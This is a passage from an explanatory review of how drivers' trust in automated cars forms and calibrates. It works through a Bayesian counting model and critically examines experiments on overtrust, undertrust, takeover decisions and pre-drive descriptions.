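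How long that takes depends on how firm the prior trust is, which a trust score does not show. If Ruth had started with α = 90 and β = 10, her trust would still have been 0.90, and a questionnaire before the first drive would have given the same score. But her trust would have changed more slowly, as if it were based on 100 earlier events instead of ten.

The table follows both drivers through the same 120 events under different assumptions about how they count.

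| Driver | Before driving | After 20 events | After 120 events | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, counting accurately | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Tom, counting accurately | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Ruth, with a firmer prior opinion | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Ruth, giving failures 2.5 times the weight | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Tom, giving failures 2.5 times the weight | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
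| Ruth, mistaking half of the failures for successes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tom, mistaking half of the successes for failures | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Unequal weights change where trust ends up. Guo and Yang show that with a car of constant reliability *r*, trust settles at

*r wˢ* / (*r wˢ* + (1 − *r*) *wᶠ*)

With equal weights this is *r*. If failures weigh 2.5 times as much as successes, a ratio that Guo and Yang use in one of their illustrations, trust in a car that succeeds 80 per cent of the time settles at about 0.62. Prior trust does not appear in the formula, so Ruth and Tom end up equally wrong. Prior trust could have a lasting effect by this route only if it changed the weights. The weak correlation between high expectations and all-or-none beliefs is a reason to doubt that it does, because it suggests that how highly people rate automation is a poor predictor of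 how harshly they treat its errors.

A driver's trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success, even if she gives both equal weight. When Ruth's trust is 0.90, one more success raises it by about 0.01 and one failure lowers it by about 0.08, although both events count as 1. The failure changes her trust more because she was not expecting it. So if a driver's trust falls sharply after a failure and recovers slowly, that alone does not show that she gives failures more weight. It can also be reasonable for her to give failures more weight when deciding how far to trust the car, because a failure at motorway speed can kill someone.

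Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones over 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did.

Not everyone learned in the way the model describes. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout. Four others reported very low trust almost the whole time, a pattern Guo and Yang call the "disbeliever". These people might have started with a very large β or given successes almost no weight, and their flat, low ratings fit either explanation. Guo and Yang suggest that a person's general propensity to trust may be involved. If so, these four cases are limited evidence that disposition can still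 affect trust after 100 trials of experience.

### Failures that the driver misses

Ruth has counted accurately so far. Suppose instead that she is on her phone during half of the car's failures and mistakes them for successes. In the first 20 events the car fails four times, but she records 18 successes and two failures, so her trust is 27/30, or 0.90. After 120 events it is 117/130, which is also 0.90, and it stays there however long she drives.

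The line is flat only because her prior trust equals the success rate she perceives. With any other prior trust, her estimate would move towards 0.90 and stop there. Either way, she never reaches 0.80, because the error is now in her evidence. Each event reduced the influence of the reviews when she counted accurately, but now that she misses failures, each one makes her more certain of the wrong figure.

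That certainty makes trust harder to correct later. If Ruth had counted accurately from the start, 40 events would have brought her trust down to 0.82. If she misses half the failures in the first 120 events and only then starts counting accurately, she needs another 520 events to reach 0.82.

This bias lasts, but it is not necessarily an effect of prior trust. If Tom also missed half the failures, perhaps because he was tired, he would end up at 0.90 too. The reviews have a lasting effect only if they cause Ruth to miss failures, and even then they may not. Suppose each driver always misses a share of failures equal to half of his or her current trust, so that a driver with trust of 0.90 misses 45 per cent. Ruth and Tom then both settle at about 0.89, so experience erases the difference between them but leaves both overtrusting the car.

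A lasting difference requires attention to change more abruptly with trust. Suppose a driver whose trust is above 0.85 feels free to read and misses half the failures, while a driver below that level watches the road and misses none. Ruth's trust then stays at 0.90, unless early bad luck pushes it below 0.85, and Tom's climbs to 0.80. They can drive the same road for years without agreeing. Whether prior trust can persist this way depends largely on whether real drivers' attention changes abruptly or gradually, which is an empirical question.

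Tom can also trust the car too little. Suppose he grabs the wheel on half of the stretches that the car would have handled, and counts each one as a failure because he believes he had to step in. His trust then settles at 0.40, half the level that the car's performance warrants. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes the general problem that people need new evidence to change their view of a system, but may have to change their behaviour before they can get it.

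Their own experiment shows that people can keep over-relying on a system even when they can see that its reliability has fallen. People used a simulated drone to look for potholes, and at each checkpoint they could accept its automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. In bad weather the drone's reliability fell from 90 to 50 per cent, while the experimenters designed the images so that people would average more than 75 per cent accuracy by eye. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. People who were over-relying on the drone did not change their behaviour unless the experimenters gave them an extra prompt.

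However, Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from participants' choices, so their result does not show which kind of bias affected them. The participants may have kept trusting the drone, or they may have stopped trusting it but kept pressing the same button.

### Why rare failures teach so little

The example has the car fail on one stretch of worn paint in five only to keep the arithmetic simple. A car that failed that often would be far too unreliable for a real road. Prior trust is harder to test with a more reliable car. Suppose the car fails on one stretch in 1,000, and both drivers watch closely and count accurately. The chance of no failures in 100 stretches is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent.

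After 100 clean stretches, Ruth's trust is 109/110 (0.99) and Tom's is 101/110 (0.92), a difference that a seven-point questionnaire might not detect. Ruth now expects a failure about once in 110 stretches, and Tom expects one about once in 12. He still thinks a failure is nine times as likely as she does, the same ratio as before they first drove the car. That ratio can't change until the car fails, because a success adds nothing to either driver's count of failures. The difference matters when they decide whether to look at a phone, because that decision depends on the chance of failure.

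A driver also learns little from a clean record about which of two good cars she has. A car that fails once in 10,000 stretches has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 100 without trouble, compared with 90 per cent for a car that fails once in 1,000. If she initially thought she was equally likely to have either car, she should be only 52 per cent confident after 100 clean stretches that she has the better one.

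Missed failures make this worse. The car would fail about once in 1,000 stretches, and if Ruth overlooks half of all failures, she has an even chance of missing the only evidence that could have changed her mind.

### What the model leaves out

Guo and Yang point out that their model assumes the system's ability is constant and every outcome is a clear success or failure that the person sees immediately. But a software update can change the system's ability, and people may count a takeover request as either a success or a failure. Their participants also had all 100 interactions within about an hour, so the results do not show what happens to trust between drives a week apart.

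The model also leaves out situational trust. A car that handles every stretch of worn lane markings in dry weather and none in fog could have an overall success rate of 80 per cent. A driver whose trust matched that figure would undertrust the car on dry days and badly overtrust it in fog. The model also treats a failure that causes a gentle wobble the same as one that sends the car into the barrier, unless the researcher gives them different weights.

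The model predicts people's stated trust, not their behaviour, and the two can change at different rates. Patton and Wickens found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust*, people's stated trust adjusted to the car's performance, while their takeover decisions still reflected the overtrust or undertrust that the experimenters had created.

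But behaviour that seems to lag may have a simpler explanation. Okamura and Yamada assume that people rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the task. Under that rule, trust can change a great deal without changing behaviour, and a tiny difference in trust can make two drivers act in opposite ways. After 120 accurately counted events, Ruth's trust is 0.81 and Tom's is 0.75. If both put their own chance of handling worn paint at 0.78, Ruth leaves the car in control and Tom takes the wheel every time. The remaining 0.06 of their original disagreement is enough to produce this difference, though it might look like habit or stubbornness to someone watching them.

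## An experiment that first created overtrust or undertrust

The main evidence that takeover decisions can lag behind stated trust comes from one experiment, which Jackie Ayoub and three colleagues describe in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They first led participants to trust or distrust an automated car (the trust precondition), then showed both groups the same mixture of good and bad driving. They chose this design partly because Schwarz and colleagues had found that drivers who received no takeover requests on a first drive did not lose trust when they received some on a second.

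### Ten videos, then twenty more

The participants were 42 university students with US driving licences and an average age of 25. They did not drive, but joined by video call and watched animated clips of a Level 3 car travelling at up to 50 miles per hour. Each clip lasted about 26 seconds and led up to a difficult situation, such as a broken-down lorry at the roadside, an animal crossing or a vehicle merging. The car handled the situation safely in the success clips but not in the failure clips, one of which showed it crashing into the lorry in fog.

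The experimenters randomly assigned people to an overtrust group or an undertrust group. Each person attended three sessions, two days apart. Every session began with ten clips, which all showed the car succeeding for the overtrust group and failing for the undertrust group. Everyone then watched 20 more clips in random order, with one, four or six failures among them, so the car's accuracy was 95, 80 or 70 per cent. Each person saw a different level of accuracy in each session.

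Each clip paused for nine seconds before the car reacted, and participants answered the first takeover question, "Would you like to take over control?" After seeing what the car did, they answered the second, "Would you like to change your previous decision?" The car never issued a takeover request, so participants had to judge for themselves when to take over.

Participants also rated their trust after the first ten clips and again after each later one. They used the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, whose development included drives with different amounts of automation. According to *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* (2020), those drives supported treating situational trust as something distinct. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how far they agreed that:

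1. they trusted the automation in this situation;
2. they would have performed better than the car;
3. the car performed well enough for them to do something else;
4. the situation was risky;
5. the car made an unsafe judgement;
6. the car reacted appropriately to its surroundings.

To turn the takeover answers into scores, Ayoub and colleagues adapted two measures from Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, a study of how people use a computer's predictions:

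agreement fraction = (clips where the first answer matched the outcome) / (all clips)

switch fraction = (clips where the second answer differed from the first) / (all clips)

The answer "yes, take over" matches a failure by the car, and "no" matches a success. If Tom asks to take over in a clip where the car would have succeeded, his agreement goes down. If he then changes his mind, his switch fraction goes up.

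### Ratings that followed the car's accuracy

The first ten clips changed how much trust people reported. After ten failures, the undertrust group's average rating was about 1.7 out of 7, far below the general trust in automated vehicles that people had reported beforehand. After ten successes, the overtrust group's average was about 5.3, somewhat above that earlier level.

Over the next 20 clips, both groups gave higher average ratings when the car was more accurate (F = 144.8, p < .001). Whether a group began with overtrust or undertrust had no detectable overall effect on its ratings (F = 0.92, p = .344). F compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected by chance, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if the condition made no difference.

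The groups did differ on two of the six items: trusting the automation in this situation (p = .045) and the car making an unsafe judgement (p = .040). Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six items. But the first is the only item that mentions trust, so it would be rash to conclude that the precondition no longer affected people's opinions.

Trust ratings changed quickly. After one further clip, the undertrust group's average rose from 1.84 to 3.95 in the 95 per cent session, from 1.64 to 3.38 in the 80 per cent session and from 1.56 to 3.30 in the 70 per cent session. The overtrust group's average fell from 5.29 to 4.45 at 80 per cent and from 5.45 to 4.33 at 70 per cent, but did not change significantly at 95 per cent. Ayoub and colleagues judged that the overtrust group had calibrated by about the second clip and the undertrust group by the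 fourth, which fits earlier findings that trust falls steeply after a failure and recovers slowly. However, the undertrust group's ratings had further to move, and a difference of two clips is hard to see in the published curves because they average neighbouring clips in groups of five.

A more basic doubt is whether the ratings show calibration at all. Five of the six items are about the situation or the car's performance in it, and participants answered after seeing how the situation ended. Their ratings dropped sharply after a failure and rose again after the next success. If a participant forgot every earlier clip and rated each success 5.3 and each failure 1.7 (roughly the averages for the first ten clips), her mean rating would still follow the car's accuracy, because she would see more failures with a less accurate car.

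| Car's accuracy | Expected mean for someone with no memory | Overtrust group after one more clip | Undertrust group after one more clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.12 | no significant change | 3.95 |
| 80% | 4.58 | 4.45 | 3.38 |
| 70% | 4.22 | 4.33 | 3.30 |

The overtrust group's ratings are close to those of the forgetful viewer, so its rapid "calibration" may only mean that some people's next clip happened to show a crash. The undertrust group rated the car about a point lower than the forgetful viewer would, which suggests that the ten failures lowered its ratings for the first few clips. This comparison is rough, since people may rate a block of ten clips differently from a single one. A better test would use only the ratings of successes, because someone who has learned that a car is unreliable should trust it less even when it does well.

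### Takeover answers that followed the precondition

The takeover answers showed the reverse pattern. The overtrust group had a higher agreement fraction than the undertrust group (F = 8.55, p = .006), while the car's accuracy had no detectable effect (p = .61). The precondition also affected the switch fraction (F = 10.05, p = .003), and accuracy again had no detectable effect (p = .158). The effect of the precondition on agreement was less uniform than the paper's discussion suggests, since the groups differed significantly at 95 per cent accuracy (p = .029) and 70 per cent (p = .006), but not at 80 per cent (p = .087).

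The abstract of the 2021 preprint reports a lower switch fraction for the undertrust group than for the overtrust group, but the results section reports a higher one, both overall and at each level of accuracy. The discussion agrees with the results section, so the abstract is probably wrong. Anyone citing the direction of this difference should check it against the journal version of June 2022.

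The arithmetic also supports the results section. If participants changed their answer whenever, and only when, the outcome proved it wrong, their switch fraction would be exactly 1 minus their agreement fraction, so the group that agreed more would have to switch less. If participants behaved roughly like this, the two behavioural results amount to a single result.

It is also unclear what a switch means. Ayoub and colleagues interpret it as relying on oneself and rejecting the car's decision. But if Tom asks to take over, sees the car steer around the lorry and changes his answer to no, he has accepted the car's decision, and the formula still counts a switch. It also counts one when Ruth leaves the car in control, watches it crash and changes her mind.

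### Whether the takeover answers measured learned trust

Ayoub and colleagues suggest that the takeover answers could reflect learned trust. On this view, people still acted on what they had learned from the first ten clips during the next 20, although their ratings of each situation had adjusted. The researchers add that such automation bias is hard to reduce, which might explain why the car's accuracy did not affect takeover answers.

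The timing of the questions gives this idea some support. At the pause, participants had not seen what the car would do and had to rely on what they already knew, but they rated the clip after seeing how it ended. The first measure is therefore more likely to reflect learned trust. However, this difference in what participants knew could also make the two measures differ even if each participant had only one attitude and reported it honestly both times.

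A more serious problem is that agreement rises with correct forecasting as well as with reliance. Someone who never takes over relies on the car equally in every session, but her agreement score falls as the car gets worse. The table shows the formula's results for five imaginary participants.

| What the participant does | 95% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes over | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
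| Always takes over | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Takes over in a fifth of clips, at random | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Takes over in half of clips, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Foresees every failure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The finding that agreement did not change with accuracy therefore doesn't show that people were equally willing to take over however accurate the car was. If most of them had left the car in control the whole time, their agreement should have dropped as failures became more common. Agreement should stay about the same if they took over about half the time, or if they could foresee failures about as well as successes.

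The overtrust group's higher agreement also has two possible explanations. Its members may have taken over less often, which would raise their scores because successes outnumbered failures in every session, or they may have been better at telling which clips would end badly. The first explanation is more plausible after ten successes, but the agreement fraction cannot distinguish between them. It also counts an unnecessary takeover and a failure to prevent a crash as equally bad, though drivers would consider the crash worse.

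The score is even harder to interpret for the first ten clips. Agreement did not differ between the groups (the preprint appears to have swapped the two relevant p-values, but neither is significant), yet the precondition may already have affected how often each group took over. The overtrust group scored a point for each "no" and the undertrust group for each "yes", so equal scores mean only that the two takeover rates add up to 100 per cent. For example, if the overtrust group took over in 30 per cent of its clips and the undertrust group in 70 per cent, both would score 0.70.

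The undertrust group switched more during the first ten clips (p = .004). But that group saw only failures in those clips, and someone who has just seen a crash has an obvious reason to change a "no" to a "yes". The difference in the later clips is better evidence because both groups then saw the same number of failures.

The experimenters did not measure takeover behaviour before the precondition, so it is impossible to tell whether ten successes made people more willing to leave the car in control, ten failures made them less willing, or both. This does not undermine the result, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with.

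### Why a lasting difference need not be a bias

The first ten clips also gave participants evidence about the car. In the 95 per cent session, the overtrust group saw 29 successes in 30 clips and the undertrust group saw 19. In the 70 per cent session, the totals were 24 and 14. If participants counted every clip equally, as in the Beta model, the overtrust group should still have trusted the car more than the undertrust group at the end of the session. Nobody told participants to disregard the first ten clips, so if the two groups took over at different rates afterwards, both may have been learning correctly from different histories.

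On this reading, the odd result is that the ratings converged, which the wording and timing of the items could explain. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the participants learned slowly, weighed the later clips unfairly, or judged the car correctly but then acted on an earlier opinion.

The experiment also gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts. A session took about 33 minutes, and a fresh block of ten successes or failures came before each new level of accuracy. By the third session, someone in the undertrust group may have expected another run of crashes. The p-values of .006 and .003 are for all 20 later clips combined, so on their own they don't rule out a difference that faded towards the end.

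The results also do not establish that the precondition affected behaviour more than ratings. The effect on agreement was significant and the effect on ratings was not, but this does not show that the two effects differed. The groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in agreement and 0.3 in ratings. With 21 people in each group, a measured difference of 0.3 is compatible with a true difference anywhere from zero to about 0.9. The precondition could therefore have affected the ratings as much as the takeover answers without the experiment detecting it.

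### Fog, snow and nothing at stake

Every failure happened in bad weather, because Ayoub and colleagues had added fog and snow to make the failures more realistic. To keep participants from using the weather to predict failures, they also put bad weather in three of the success scenarios and told participants that the car could fail in any conditions.

A participant who noticed this could ignore the car's record and ask to take over whenever she saw fog or snow. Even if all three bad-weather successes appeared among the 20 later clips, she would be wrong only three times, and her agreement would be 0.85 at every level of accuracy. If participants used this rule to some extent, that could explain why agreement stayed flat as the car got worse.

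The weather is a poorer explanation for the difference between the groups. The undertrust group had just watched ten failures in fog and snow, so it had more chance to learn the rule. That should have raised its agreement, but its agreement was lower. The ten crashes may have made its members wary in clear weather too, where they had not yet seen the car drive. That would be a real effect of earlier trust, and an undesirable one, since every takeover in clear weather was unnecessary.

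It is also unclear how well answers about a video predict what a driver would do. Participants could ask to take over without effort or risk. A real Level 3 driver would have to put down her phone and find the wheel, perhaps in much less than nine seconds, and a wrong decision could hurt her. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but a student watching an animation has little at stake. Participants also had no chance to form habits, so if earlier trust persists partly through where drivers put their hands or how often they look up, answers on a screen would not show that effect.

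Videos can change what people say about a machine, though. Jin and colleagues showed one group half an hour of automated cars driving well, and another group half an hour of them driving badly, for example by turning into traffic. Learned trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, both by a large amount. Participants could see one another's reactions, which may have strengthened the effect. But this was true of both groups, and their trust changed in opposite directions, so the footage must have started the changes.

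A week later, the same people watched a power plant or a robotic assembly line working well. Jin and colleagues had predicted that those who had seen bad driving would trust the new machine less. At the start, trust did not detectably differ between the groups. By the end, those who had seen bad driving trusted the machine more on average, although only two of the four comparisons between groups were significant. Contrast may explain this, since a competent machine looks better to someone who expects little.

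If contrast worked the same way within a session, the undertrust group in the takeover experiment should have rated the first success it saw after ten crashes generously. Its low ratings after one further clip suggest otherwise. But the two studies are hard to compare directly, because a power plant is a different system from the car that people had learned to distrust. Jin and colleagues also did not measure anything equivalent to a takeover. Their results support using videos to create stated trust or distrust, but do not show that either would carry over into behaviour.

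Three of the same researchers later used a driving simulator instead of videos. In *Building Contextualized Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) tested 70 people with cars of varying reliability and identified three profiles of trust, including "confident copilots" and "myopic pragmatists". The average over 21 people in the earlier experiment could likewise combine some people whom the precondition stopped affecting at once with others whom it affected throughout.

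### When words and behaviour agree

Stated trust and behaviour rarely diverged in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, which suggests that they did not measure different things. Nearly 2,000 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, saw a computer model's predictions and could then revise their answers. Some had heard that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate, while others had heard nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, after 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had been right on 80 per cent of them.

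The advertised accuracy affected both how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. Before people saw the model's actual record, the advertised accuracy accounted for 3.6 per cent of the variation in agreement, 6.1 per cent in switching and 4.9 per cent in stated trust. Afterwards it accounted for 0.7, 1.4 and 0.8 per cent, so seeing the record removed most of the effect on behaviour and a similar share of the effect on stated trust.

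A later experiment by Yin and colleagues, with 1,042 people, came closer to establishing different levels of trust first. The model was right in 55, 80 or 100 per cent of the first 20 tasks, and then made the same predictions for everyone in the next 20. People who had seen the model do better in the first half followed it more in the second and said they trusted it more. Earlier experience thus affected behaviour, but participants could not correct this effect because they got no feedback on the later predictions until they had finished.

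The fractions in these experiments have the same names as those in the driving study but are calculated differently. Yin and colleagues compared a person's final answer with the model's advice, while Ayoub and colleagues compared the first answer with whether the car went on to succeed. Yin and colleagues counted a switch only when a person changed their answer towards the model's prediction, and their fraction covers only tasks where the person and the model had disagreed, so more switching means more trust. Ayoub and colleagues counted changes in either direction and took more switching to mean less trust.

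The studies also asked about trust differently. Yin and colleagues asked people at the end how much they had trusted the model over each set of 20 tasks, so the question covered the same period as the behaviour and also concerned the model in general. In the driving study, the trust rating concerned a single clip that had just ended, while the takeover answer concerned one that had not ended. The measures may have agreed in one study and not the other because the researchers asked different questions, rather than because of a deeper separation between attitude and action.

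Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, found that the trust drivers reported did not match their behaviour. They tested 25 drivers in a simulator. Some received instructions for a Level 2 car and the rest for a Level 3 car, but the simulated car behaved identically for both groups. Each driver went through eight near misses, in which an experimenter steered another vehicle towards a collision. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel) and took higher hand positions as a sign of lower trust.

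The Level 2 drivers averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 drivers 2.45 (p = .007), while two trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. Petkac and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires missed a difference in trust, perhaps because drivers' memories had faded by the time they filled them in. But the Level 2 drivers had been told to keep their hands on the wheel, and the Level 3 drivers only to be ready to take over. A Level 2 driver who trusted the car completely would still have held the wheel if she followed the instructions. Petkac and colleagues accept that compliance may explain part of the result, but it could explain nearly all of it.

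Hand position was also a doubtful measure of trust within each group. Its only significant correlation with any part of either questionnaire was among the Level 3 drivers, where those who reported less distrust tended to hold their hands higher (r = −0.65), the opposite of what the scoring assumed. With only a dozen or so people, this correlation may be due to chance, but it does not support using hand position to measure distrust.

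None of these studies measured trust and reliance at the same moment. In the takeover experiment, the experimenters could do this by asking participants to rate their trust during the nine-second pause, before they knew how the clip would end. They could also report each group's takeover rates separately for failures and successes, instead of combining them in one score. If earlier trust only changed people's willingness to rely on the car, both rates should shift in the same direction. If the two groups gave equal trust ratings during the pause but took over at different rates, forecasting and the timing of the questions could no longer explain the gap between people's stated trust and their behavior.

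## What drivers are told before the first drive

The two groups in the takeover experiment had seen different performance from the car, so even careful observers could have formed different opinions of it. Ruth and Tom have only reviews and a video to go on, so experiments that give people different descriptions of the same car are closer to their situation. If experimenters assign the descriptions at random and the car then behaves identically for everyone, any later difference between the groups comes from the descriptions or chance.

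One short drive is enough to show that a description mattered. To find out whether its effect wears off, experimenters have to keep measuring.

### Six collisions after a reassuring introduction

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) summarises a German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018). Forty people received introductory material designed either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 car. They then spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway, doing a task unrelated to driving between three traffic situations. They could choose whether to take over in the first and third situations, but in the second they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

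The material produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. The trust-raised group also looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at the task. In the second situation, they took control an average of 1,154 milliseconds later, during which a car at 120 km/h covers about 38 metres. Their smallest time to collision (the time left before impact if nothing changed speed) was 933 milliseconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 50.

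This is strong evidence that what drivers are told beforehand can change what happens minutes later, at least in a simulator. It also fits the earlier explanation that trusting drivers look up less and so miss what the car is doing. Trust may not be the whole explanation, though. Participants who read that the car can fail could take this as a hint to watch the road, without trusting the car any less.

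One result in the experiment's abstract seems to contradict the others. The trust-raised group reportedly had 3.65 times the other group's odds of overruling the car in the first situation and five times the odds in the third. If five out of 20 people in the other group overruled the car, 3.65 times the odds would mean about 11 out of 20 in the trust-raised group. It would be odd for people who trusted the car more and watched the road less to overrule it so much more often.

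Singer and Jenness describe the result the opposite way, saying that the group whose trust had been raised was less likely to intervene when the car might not be driving safely. Their version is more believable, because a collision in the second situation might explain extra interventions in the third but not in the first. The abstract probably has the groups swapped, in which case 3.65 and 5 are the odds of not intervening. The figures are worth checking against the paper's tables before they are quoted.

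If that reading is right, the effect of the introduction seems to have lasted into the third situation. Some of the trust-raised group had just crashed and others had come close, yet the group still interfered with the car less than the other group did. With 40 people, the rise from 3.65 to 5 means nothing in itself, but there is no sign that the effect was wearing off by the end of the 17 minutes.

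### Three descriptions of one cruise control

In a longer study, Beggiato and Krems split 51 drivers into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of adaptive cruise control. One description was correct, one was idealised and left out the system's problems, and one was over-critical and added problems that never occurred. All three groups then used the same system to drive the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times in six weeks.

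*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation that covers this experiment and the ten-drive on-road study mentioned earlier, reports that the groups' understanding of the system converged on that of the correctly informed group, but their trust did not. Trust rose steadily in both the correctly informed group and the over-critical group, which had started lower. In the idealised group, it fell from drive to drive without recovering. Singer and Jenness note that by the last drive this group, which had been given the most favourable description, trusted the system least.

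Slow learning can't easily produce a reversal like that. Suppose Ruth reads the idealised description and starts at 0.90 in the counting model (α = 9, β = 1), while Tom reads the over-critical one and starts at 0.70 (α = 7, β = 3). The system then handles 16 out of 20 situations. If both count every event equally, Ruth ends at 25/30, or 0.83, and Tom at 23/30, or 0.77. Because their starting opinions were equally firm, further events counted this way would keep narrowing the gap but never reverse it.

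But suppose Tom doesn't count the four failures, because he had read about all of them and expected them. His trust then rises to 23/26, or 0.88, while Ruth's falls, as in the experiment. These numbers are invented, and drivers may have discounted expected failures only in part. Still, the reversal suggests that the descriptions changed how much a failure counted, as well as where trust began.

Whether Tom's 0.88 is overtrust in a system that works 80 per cent of the time depends on what he does at the limits he knows about. The experimenters measured such behaviour with a visual task that participants worked on throughout each drive, taking a drop in pace as a sign that they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once, and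 they continued to do so on later drives.

One encounter was enough to change the idealised group's behaviour in that situation, though its stated trust kept falling. In the takeover experiment, by contrast, participants adjusted their ratings but not their takeover answers. The results may differ because of how specific the lesson was. A driver who has once seen the cruise control lose the car ahead knows exactly when to look up next time, and can do so whatever she thinks of the system as a whole.

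A driver given an idealised description of the system is unprepared for her first encounter with its limitations, and on a real road she may not get a second chance.

Drivers who had read about problems that did not exist stopped watching for them by the second drive, which did no harm. But a driver cannot tell a limit that doesn't exist from one she hasn't reached yet. Drivers in the on-road study similarly lost track of real limits they had read about in the manual. Drivers depend on the manual most for these limits, because they seldom learn about them from experience. The dissertation therefore recommends periodic reminders.

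In the on-road study, trust levelled off after 185 kilometres, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. Because every driver had read the same manual, the study shows how trust develops after good information, but not how much of that development the information caused.

### Malfunctions that drivers had heard about

The Ulm group looked more closely at malfunctions in automated cars. In the first of its two simulator studies, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove and overtook by itself. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For one group of participants, the car malfunctioned about halfway through. It gave a warning signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

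Average trust in the group whose car malfunctioned fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after one more manoeuvre. At the last of the seven manoeuvres it was 5.99, not significantly different from the 5.72 among people whose car had not malfunctioned. An early takeover request produced a similar dip and recovery. Trust fell again after a second request near the end, and had not recovered by the final rating. But the experimenters took only one rating after the car resumed driving, so they may have stopped too soon to see a recovery.

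The second study, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation could prevent the dip. Half the participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced one of these stops during practice. The rest heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. The explanation did not noticeably lower trust before the main drive, which averaged 5.19 with it and 5.33 without it (p = .630).

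| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later | Size of the dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 0.45 |
| Malfunction, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 0.12 |
| Explanation, but no malfunction | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 0.22 |

The last column compares the middle rating with the average of the ratings on either side. For the group without a malfunction, the ratings come from the same points in the drive.

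The dip was significant only without an explanation, and the researchers concluded that the explanation had prevented it. However, they did not compare the two dips directly. A rough calculation from their published averages and test statistics gives a difference of about a third of a point, with p around .14. The explanation may well have helped, but the study was too small to establish that it did.

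The bottom row of the table shows that people whose car drove faultlessly lowered their ratings at that moment more than people who had experienced an explained malfunction. The researchers suspect that people were more critical because the questionnaire was longer at that point than at the ones around it. Part of every drop in the table may therefore be unrelated to the car.

It is also unclear whether the explanation or the practice stop produced the effect. A comparison with the first study suggests it was the explanation, because everyone in that study had experienced a malfunction during practice without learning the reason for it, and trust still dipped when another occurred. But the two studies differed in other ways, including the takeover requests.

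A full recovery of trust may or may not reflect good calibration. A driver who kept count would trust a car slightly less after it had broken down once in seven manoeuvres. But the car did stop safely, and she might reasonably see that as good performance.

The Ulm studies recorded trust but not behaviour. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) recorded both, again with a simulated Level 3 car, but did not vary what drivers knew in advance. Trust dropped immediately after the automation failed, then fully recovered over time. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the failure began, and soon went back to watching it less. Here too, behaviour adjusted at least as fast as stated trust, so behaviour does not always lag behind trust as it did in the takeover experiment.

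### Brands, test results and newspaper articles

Much of what people hear about an automated car is about its maker or its test results rather than what to do at the wheel. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues studied both kinds of information online with 519 participants. Each participant read the results of a fictional test in which a Level 3 system proved either reliable or unreliable. The system's brand had a below-average, average or above-average reputation.

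Reliability and brand both affected trust. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking things through, relied on the test results more than others did. The same leaflet could therefore leave Ruth and Tom with different levels of trust before their first drive. The effect of brand is less certain than that of reliability, because another online study, by Forster and colleagues, found an effect of reliability information but none of brand reputation.

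Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, mention that null result but report a strong link in their own study. They asked 206 Japanese drivers to rate nine real car brands, then an imaginary Level 5 car from each brand. Trust in the brand predicted trust in the imaginary car with a standardised coefficient of 0.652, accounting for about 43 per cent of the variation.

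That figure probably overstates the effect of brand. Participants rated the brand and the car in the same questionnaire, and someone who likes a company tends to give high marks to anything with its name on it. Neither survey used random assignment to change participants' existing opinions of the brands. Participants also didn't drive in either survey, so the results concern only initial learned trust and don't show whether brand still matters after a week of driving.

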